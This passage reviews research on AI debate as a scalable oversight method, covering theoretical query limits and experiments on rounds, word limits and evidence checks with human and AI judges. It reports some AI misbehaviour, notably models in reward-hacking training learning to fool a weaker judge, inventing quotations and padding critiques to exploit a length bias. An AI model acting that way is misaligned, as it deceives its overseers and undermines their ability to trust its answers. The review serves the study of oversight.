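Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better in this setting. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who is right 99% of the time needs at least 0.98 × ρ^*d* human judgments (63 in the first row), even if the checker can see the whole argument in advance. The count includes any judgments that Bob consults, and the proof assumes that each basic claim involves a different question for the person.

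Cross-examination can work with 26 queries for a million aspects because Bob knows which gate is wrong. In the new lower bound, he can learn whether a basic claim is false only by asking for a human judgment. The proof treats these judgments as a *black box*, so the debaters can ask for answers but can't use any knowledge of how a person reaches them. Bob might do better if he understood the subject well enough to guess where the error is.

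The limit on sensitivity also rules out some true claims. If the listener allowed a sensitivity of at most 2 in the five-aspect dispute, an honest Alice could defend the right answer in only 12 of the 32 states. The other 20 are three-to-two splits, in which a single false entry would change the result. Li and colleagues think that such a restriction is reasonable when the evidence consists of fuzzy human judgments. (When an answer survives a few wrong judgments, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that the listener may not even need a second debater.)

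Prover-estimator debate is less suitable for a mathematical proof, where one wrong step can make the whole argument fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and keep prover-estimator debate for less exact subclaims. That wouldn't help with the physics debates, where the arguments were in ordinary language. Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that she didn't think the protocol solved the examples from her work with Christiano.

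Both protocols also depend on the person giving the right answer at the end. If people tend to believe a certain kind of false statement, Alice can steer the debate towards it, and repeating the debate won't correct the error. Irving acknowledged in the same discussion that systematic human bias could make the method fail.

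## Experiments that limit rounds and words

The theorems above assume debaters who argue as well as possible. Experiments use particular people and AI models, who overlook good arguments and accept bad ones. Most experiments also test only one debate length, so they measure whether a short debate helps, not whether a longer one would help more.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, studied debates in which each side had three turns of about 100 words, or roughly 600 words in all. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about a little-known technology. For example, one said that US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the other said that it had only supported exploratory research. People chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half began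 with a false belief about the general topic.

The debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who instead questioned a single adviser for three rounds. Because the two groups started from different points, the changes are more informative than the final figures. The next table adds six AI listeners who judged the debates without instructions about what to believe.

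| Listener | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Five of the six were still right far more often than the people, probably because their training had covered many of the facts, which left the debate little to add. When the experimenters told models to start from a true belief in half the cases and a false one in the other half, accuracy began near 50%. Debate then raised it by 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o, but hardly changed it for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. Some of these models may have kept the false belief because the prompt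 assigned it to them.

Every debate in this study had three rounds, so we can't tell whether people would have done as well after one round, or better after six. Some participants spent another three to ten minutes discussing the question in small groups after the debate. The debate had raised their accuracy from 52% to 63%, and after the discussion it was 62%.

### Adding a rebuttal

Three other studies from 2026 changed the number of turns. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model writes a computer program or solves a visual puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees with the answer and why. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is correct. Unlike a debater in the formal models, the critic is free to agree.

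Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. They scored the listener with macro-F1, which averages how well it recognises right answers and wrong ones. With three pairs, the listener scored 14 to 16 points higher after a debate than after hearing only the solver defend the answer, though one of these gains shrank from 14 points to 7 under a simpler prompt. With the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

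They then removed the later speeches, leaving only the answer and the critic's opening. For the three pairs where debate helped, the listener reached the same verdict on the short and full versions in 94% to 99% of cases, and the scores were statistically indistinguishable, so the first critique accounted for the whole benefit.

In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the listener at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the listener tended to summarise the critic instead of checking its objection. Without a critic, one listener, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, this share was 16% after the opening alone and 31% after the full debate. Verdicts after the full debate were no more accurate than those after the opening.

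Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a case where an extra turn did help. They trained a model on competition mathematics, using the verdict of a weaker model, the listener, as the reward. A known danger of such training is that the model can learn to convince the listener instead of solving the problem. In the debates, the same model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. In some versions Alice then writes a rebuttal.

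Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as she learned to fool the listener. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and remained high for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. In preliminary experiments with the standard listener, whose judgment was already stable, a rebuttal gave no further advantage.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the listener by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The rebuttal now helped keep the listener's verdicts closer to the truth during training, and Alice became nearly as accurate as she had been with the standard listener and no rebuttal. But her rebuttals were not well argued, and she filled them with bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob.

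A rebuttal makes the debate longer, but it also lets Alice speak last. Alice is right more often than not, so a listener who favours the last speaker would make fewer mistakes after a rebuttal even if it contained nothing new. Bob easily swayed the weakened listener when he spoke last, so this is a serious alternative explanation.

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used selection to approximate training with less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, and the group favoured those that a weaker AI listener rated most highly. When there was no critic, stronger selection on programming questions raised the listener's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critique reversed the decline. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming questions and visual puzzles, but lowered it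 on proofs in Lean.

Arcadia Alignment also checked whether the additional text alone explained the gains. It gave the solver extra thinking space equal to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on proofs. The main comparison covers only 28 questions, and it measures whether the selected solutions are correct rather than how often the listener's verdicts are correct. The critics had no private reasoning, and they often listed several supposed flaws before finding a real one. By then, the listener distrusted them.

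Some researchers instead let AI models discuss a question among themselves and take the group's answer. No model has to defend a fixed side and there is no separate listener, so these tests are only indirect evidence. In a trial on 50 graduate-level science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that three models made most of their gains by the fourth round and improved little afterwards. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tried one to five rounds between two models and got the best final accuracy, 79.7%, with a single round. In longer exchanges, one model sometimes got stuck in a loop.

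### Limits on words

Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the number of words. In early experiments without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer during training, and he soon won almost every debate because the listener favoured long texts. Nearly two thirds of Alice's answers were right when training began, so many of these victories must have been undeserved. A penalty for critiques over 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although Alice's accuracy remained stable.

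The earlier proof that a higher limit cannot hurt assumes the listener can ignore the extra material. Kenton and colleagues' listener couldn't, so under a generous limit Bob could win even when he was wrong. A strict limit also has a drawback, since 100 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked AI debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words about a story that the listener could not read. When GPT-4-Turbo was the listener, longer arguments won more often. This explains why experimenters give both sides the same limit. It doesn't show whether raising the limit for both sides would lead the listener to make more mistakes, because the honest debater could also write more.

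Khan and colleagues also compared arguments of 80–110 words with arguments of 300–350 words before human listeners. In all their experiments with human listeners and GPT-4 debaters, the listeners' accuracy on fixed transcripts ranged from 86% to 92%. The experiments differed in their questions and prompts as well as their word limits, but the narrow range suggests that word limits had no large effect. Of 16 listeners surveyed, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge, and 38% said length made no difference.

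### Earlier tests of rounds

The story questions come from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions that two earlier studies also used. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) followed up a negative result from debates with one argument per side. They added a round of counter-arguments by professional writers to test whether debate needed a back-and-forth to be useful.

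Readers judged between two answers after seeing an argument and supporting extracts for each, then judged again after seeing the counter-arguments and more extracts. For comparison, readers made other judgments with extracts but no arguments. They could also look at the story, but had only five minutes for each judgment.

| | Right after the first round | Right after the second round |
|---|---|---|
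| Arguments and extracts | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Extracts only | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Arguments and extracts, high penalty for errors | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Extracts only, high penalty for errors | 63.3% | 66.7% |

Neither the arguments nor the second round had a significant effect. In the last two rows, readers had a strong incentive to abstain when unsure. Their accuracy rose in the second round because they abstained less, while the share of wrong answers stayed the same. Accuracy rose almost as much without arguments, so the counter-arguments probably weren't the reason. The readers could also consult the story, and a debate may help less when readers can look things up.

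Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the listener and let the listener decide when to stop. Most of the debaters were university students with experience in competitive debating. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including 250 characters of verified quotation. At the end, the listener gave a probability for each answer and scored

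log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability given to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the listener asked for another round. An extra round that raised *p* from 80% to 83% would just about pay for itself.

| Who argued | Average rounds | Accuracy | Gain per round, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 2.7 | 84% | 0.09 |
| One person as adviser | 4.0 | 74% | 0.01 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 3.8 | 78% | 0.00 |
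| GPT-4 as adviser | 4.2 | 80% | 0.01 |

The last column shows how much an average round added to log₂(*p*). A round of debate between two people added more than the 0.05 penalty for each round. A round with a single human adviser did not, and listeners who heard one ended with a lower average score (−1.24) than they would have got by stopping at once and giving each answer 50% (−1). Debates between people were shorter and more accurate than sessions with a human adviser.

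We can't tell from these averages what happens when a debate gets longer, because listeners presumably asked for more rounds when the question was hard. Michael and colleagues found that a quarter of the mistakes in human debates came after the listener stopped at one round, and another 8% came when the listener changed sides and stopped immediately. They suggest requiring an extra round in both situations. The advice is sensible, since a single round gives nobody a chance to reply, but the evidence is thin. There were only about 24 mistakes, so a quarter is about six debates. We would also need to know how many correct verdicts came after one round.

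Khan and colleagues later used only AI debaters and fixed each debate at three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Human listeners were right in 88% of debates, compared with 78% after hearing a single adviser and 60% with no help. For AI listeners, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

One experiment tested the effect of length with debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions. AI listeners did best after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. With a single adviser, extra rounds improved accuracy, possibly because the listener deferred less as it asked more questions.

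Khan and colleagues kept three rounds so that a debater could criticise the opponent in the second and answer criticism in the third. The human listeners seem to have valued this. None of those surveyed said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. No human listener in the study judged a longer debate, so the study did not test this preference.

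### Whether more argument helps

In theory, a listener who commits to the best rule for each length does at least as well with more arguments. The experiments show no steady improvement. The first reply often helps a great deal, while later turns help some listeners, make no difference to others and mislead a few. These results don't refute the theory, because no listener had worked out the best rule for any length.

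Listeners may take arguments at face value, in which case extra rounds can turn a right verdict into a wrong one. That could explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline and the success of Bob's long critiques, but it doesn't fit the three pairs in Elasky and colleagues' study where debate worked. Those listeners checked for themselves in at least nine out of ten correct verdicts, yet the later speeches added nothing.

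Repetition is a better explanation for rounds that make no difference. In Michael and colleagues' debates, 35% of the material that GPT-4 quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. Repeated quotations were also a common problem in the debates that Khan and colleagues' human listeners judged incorrectly. But repetition alone should not change a listener's accuracy, so it can explain a decline only if the listener mistakes it for new support.

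In Elasky and colleagues' tasks, the decisive point probably came early, because a single input that makes a program fail is enough to reject the program. Similarly, in the theory, one challenge to a false claim can settle a debate. With a question about a story, however, a misleading quotation may look convincing until a later round, when the opponent can supply the sentence that follows it in the story.

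Khan and colleagues suggest that the wrong debater becomes more persuasive to AI listeners in later rounds. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated candidate arguments in their own debates, its ratings fell from round to round for the wrong debater and rose for the correct one. The suggestion may still be right for weaker listeners such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The debaters' mistakes make all of these results harder to interpret. In Khan and colleagues' study, the correct debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates that people misjudged. In Michael and colleagues' study, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of such debates. Better debaters might need only one round to settle a question, or they might use extra rounds to expose errors that these debaters missed. Dishonest debaters could improve too. The closest test of this is Kenton and colleagues' training, in which Bob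 learned to invent quotations when the listener was weak.

Few of these studies change only the limit. Adding a rebuttal changes who speaks last, an extra round usually adds words, and a listener who decides when to stop will choose longer debates for harder questions. A cleaner test would use the same questions and debaters at several lengths, keep the total number of words constant in one version, and alternate who speaks last. It would also tell the debaters the limit in advance instead of cutting off a long debate after its first round, because debaters who know they have only one turn may choose a different argument.

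## Experiments that limit evidence or checks

Experimenters who limit the number of facts in a debate can often calculate the best rule for reaching a verdict and compare real listeners with it. If they limit rounds or words instead, they can't easily tell how well a listener could have done.

### Which single reply people choose

Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University which single reply they would make in the dispute about education in the world's capitals. To counter the bad news from Bangkok, 50% of 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any one of the other three cities. When the bad news came from Amsterdam instead, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels.

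Some students may have assumed that schools in nearby cities tend to improve or decline together. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore gave the television dispute to 58 other students, and 69% chose to answer Tuesday's report with Wednesday's rather than Thursday's.

These answers show which reply people expect to persuade a listener. They don't measure accuracy, because no listener gave a verdict and the questions don't specify which side was right. Glazer and Rubinstein wanted more research before treating the pattern as established.

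The preference for the nearer day could help a listener even though only 69% of debaters share it. Suppose each report is equally likely to favour either channel, the reply must concern Wednesday or Thursday, and a debater whose channel is favoured by both reports shows Thursday's 31% of the time. If the debater shows Thursday's report, there is a 76% chance that Wednesday's favours the opponent. If every debater preferred the nearer day, the listener could be certain that it does.

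### Seeing one card out of two

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) turned Glazer and Rubinstein's one-speaker models into a card game and had 540 students at the University of Nottingham play it. The speaker gets two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and wants the listener to accept the hand whatever it contains. The listener earns a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. A good hand adds up to at least 11 in one version and at least 9 in the other.

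The speaker first stated the value of both cards, truthfully or not. Depending on the session, the listener then saw neither card, one card of the listener's choice, or one card of the speaker's choice. Each student kept the same role for 30 rounds, and partners changed at random.

When a good hand must total at least 11, the best rule is to accept only hands with at least one card of 7 or more. This rule corresponds to the two-thirds bar in the earlier example with two task scores. It wrongly accepts 12 of the 81 possible hands, such as 7 and 3, and wrongly rejects three, such as 6 and 5, so the verdict is right 81% of the time.

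The table compares the students' accuracy with the accuracy of the most accurate equilibrium, and with that of a listener who knew how these particular speakers behaved and made the best use of that knowledge.

| Good hand | Card the listener sees | Students | Best equilibrium | Best response to these speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | None | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| 11 or more | Listener's choice | 78% | 81% | 85% |
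| 11 or more | Speaker's choice | 77% | 81% | 83% |
| 9 or more | None | 64% | 66% | 72% |
| 9 or more | Listener's choice | 87% | 89% | 88% |
| 9 or more | Speaker's choice | 83% | 89% | 89% |

Seeing one card raised accuracy by 19 to 26 percentage points but didn't make the speakers much more honest. They admitted to a bad hand between 12% and 23% of the time, with small differences between sessions with and without evidence.

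The speakers' unproven statements contained some information because a few speakers told the truth even when it hurt them, although in theory the statements should have been useless. Listeners who saw no card did not benefit from this information. When a good hand needed 11, they would have done better to reject every hand, which is right 56% of the time.

Glazer and Rubinstein's theory also predicts that the listener does equally well whether the speaker or the listener chooses the card. Burdea and colleagues found no significant difference, but with only eight independent groups for each type of session, they could have missed a small one. But the listeners made different mistakes in the two cases. In the version that required 11, speakers who claimed a good hand showed their higher card 96% of the time. Listeners who could choose the card checked the higher claim only 65% of the time and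 mainly used the check to catch lies. They rejected 95% of the hands in which the card contradicted the claim and accepted most of the rest.

When the speaker chose the card, it almost always matched the claim, so the listener had to judge whether its value was high enough. Listeners were too lenient. They accepted more than 40% of the hands in which the speaker claimed a good hand and showed a 6 that matched the claim. If 6 is the higher of the two cards, the hand reaches 11 in only 3 of 11 cases. With a 7 as the higher card, it does so in 7 of 13, which is just enough to justify accepting.

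A simple rule for each case would have brought the listeners within 1% of the best possible result. When the speaker chooses the card, the listener accepts if the speaker claims a good hand and shows a 7 or higher. When the listener chooses, the listener checks the higher claim and accepts if it is true and the same conditions are met. Against these speakers, the first rule is right 82% of the time and the second 85%.

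Checking a random card and accepting any good claim that the card doesn't contradict would have been right 79% of the time, about as often as the students who could choose which card to check. But that rule depends on the speakers' restraint. Of the 45 bad hands, all but a pair of ones can be made to look good by misreporting a single card, so a determined speaker would escape detection half the time. A new calculation shows that accuracy would then fall to 73%. The bar of 7 would still give 81%, because it depends on the card the listener sees, not on what the speaker reports.

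### Choosing from a larger pool of evidence

A speaker with only two cards has little to choose from. In the urn model of Farina and colleagues, a speaker may have up to fifty balls to choose from. They tested the model with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. The speaker knew whether the urn was red or yellow and could show at most one or three balls. The listener then stated the probability that the urn was red.

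The table shows three correlations with the true colour. The predicted values differ slightly from those given earlier because they use the balls the students actually drew. The fourth column shows what an ideal listener could have learned from the speakers' choices, and the last shows what the students learned.

| Limit on balls shown | Balls available | Predicted | Ideal listener | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
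| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With ten balls available, the correlation more than doubled when the limit rose from one ball to three, as the theory predicts. With fifty available, the students learned no more from three balls than from one, and the small drop in the table is not statistically significant. Farina and colleagues conclude that a higher limit always benefits the listener, as their theory implies, but their data support this only when ten balls are available.

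The listeners did discount selected evidence. When the speaker showed them a ball marked A, the best evidence for red, they put the probability of red at 82% on average if the speaker had only that ball, and at 64% if the speaker had fifty. The 82% is exactly right for a ball drawn at random. The 64% should be about 50% in the predicted equilibrium, because almost any urn yields at least one A in fifty draws.

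Some of that difference arose because a minority of speakers were reluctant to show misleading balls when the urn was yellow, which made an A better evidence than the theory assumes. Even after allowing for this, listeners who saw one ball out of fifty overestimated the probability of red by about 10 points on average. When Farina and colleagues compared evidence of equal quality from small and large pools, listeners lowered their guesses by about two thirds of the right amount in three comparisons and by four fifths in the fourth. A mixture of sceptical listeners and listeners who took the evidence at face value would produce a similar pattern.

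The reluctant speakers are also the reason the students learned far more than predicted from one ball out of fifty. These speakers gave up money to avoid misleading anyone. In the sessions with three balls out of fifty, they made up 17% of speakers and earned about 51 points per round, compared with 65 for those who showed their best evidence. A debater who cared only about winning would not hold back in this way, so the students probably did better than a listener could expect to do with such a debater.

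*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports that when speakers could disclose two attributes instead of one, they revealed more unfavourable information because they expected listeners to be suspicious of anything missing. The listeners did not become more suspicious. A higher limit can therefore bring out more evidence even if listeners don't reason as the theory assumes, as long as speakers think they do.

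All of these games have a single speaker. Dickson, Hafer and Landa (2008), in *Rules of Debate*, ran a laboratory experiment with two speakers, but studied whether they choose to argue at all. In their model, a listener who isn't convinced by an argument may still learn from it that the other side is right. If this is likely, speakers tend to stay silent whatever the procedural rule, but if it is unlikely, the rule has a large effect on how much they say. The students' behaviour broadly matched these predictions. So even when the rules allow two arguments, the listener may not hear both.

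### Six measurements out of 44

In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) strictly limited the facts that the listener saw in a debate between two opposed AI debaters. They used the hospital records of 18,585 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each state consisted of 44 facts about a patient, mostly measurements. The debaters argued for different doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The listener, a small neural network, saw six of the facts in the main tests and four in another version. Its verdict counted as right if it preferred the doctor's actual treatment over a randomly chosen alternative.

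| Who chooses the six facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 65% |
| A debater for the right treatment | Nearly 90% |
| A debater trained without an opponent, then an opponent, three each | 38% |
| A debater trained against an opponent, taking turns with an opponent, three each | About 85% |

The debater had the right answer in advance and argued only for that treatment, so the 90% result mainly shows that it could persuade this listener. The 85% result is better evidence for debate, because Sukovic and Radanovic trained a separate opponent to defeat each debater.

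Sukovic and Radanovic trained the listener on randomly chosen facts, so it treats the debaters' evidence as if it were also chosen at random. In the five-aspect dispute, such a listener can do worse with debaters than without them, but in this experiment it did better with opposed debaters than with random facts. This is probably because some measurements matter much more than others when choosing a treatment, and the debaters can find the important ones, whereas the five aspects all matter equally.

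The gap between 38% and 85% probably overstates the benefit of training against an opponent, because the debater that scored 38% had to choose all three of its facts before its opponent chose any, while the other could respond as the debate went on. The doctor also may not have chosen the best treatment.

### When a few checks made the listener less accurate

In a small experiment from 2026, an AI listener did worse when it could check a few facts than when it could check none. Manifund's *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, a request for money to extend the work, calls this result counterintuitive.

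The experiment used page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, could read the description of a world and argued for opposite answers to a question about it, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an economy. Each debater made three statements. The listener could not read the description, but could ask another copy of Llama whether the description supported a particular assertion. That copy could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

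Each figure in the first four rows of the table comes from 318 debates, three on each of 106 questions. The last row comes from 39 debates. The larger listener was the same model as the debaters, and the smaller one was Llama 3 8B.

| Checks allowed | Wrong verdicts, larger listener | Wrong verdicts, smaller listener |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
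| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

For the larger listener, two checks increased the number of wrong verdicts from 6 to 30, too large an increase to attribute to chance. The evidence is weaker for the smaller listener, whose wrong verdicts rose only from 59 to 68 with one check. It is unclear whether twenty checks are better than none, because a listener who is wrong 1.9% of the time would judge 39 debates without a wrong verdict nearly half the time.

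The experimenter read the debates that a listener had judged correctly without checks and wrongly with them. One of the two main problems, found in about 60% of the larger listener's cases, was that the listener checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and got the answer "no". For example, one check was whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it, so the answer should have been "not addressed".

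The other problem accounted for about 80% of the smaller listener's cases. In these cases, the listener checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument.

In theory, neither problem should make a listener less accurate, because a listener can always ignore the checks. Even an unreliable check is harmless if the listener knows how unreliable it is. Suppose the listener is 98% sure that a debater is honest, and a check returns "no" for 10% of an honest debater's claims and 60% of a dishonest one's. After one "no", the listener should still be 89% sure, so the verdict should not change. The AI listeners apparently gave single answers far too much weight.

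The students in the card game also made poor use of their checks, yet a single check improved their accuracy by more than 20 points. Their checks were always correct, and both cards always counted towards the answer. The students also had much more room to improve, since they were right only 52% or 64% of the time without a check. The larger Llama listener was already right 98% of the time, so checks could barely improve its accuracy and could easily reduce it. Both Llama models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might choose and interpret checks better. A follow-up was still running in September 2026, according to a progress report on Manifund.

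In the cross-examination that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, the opponent decides which step the listener checks. That would probably reduce irrelevant checks, because an honest debater would point to a false statement instead of a true one that doesn't matter. But it would make the listener's wrong answers more dangerous, because the verdict would depend on that one check. If the listener wrongly rejected an honest debater's claim, that debater would lose.
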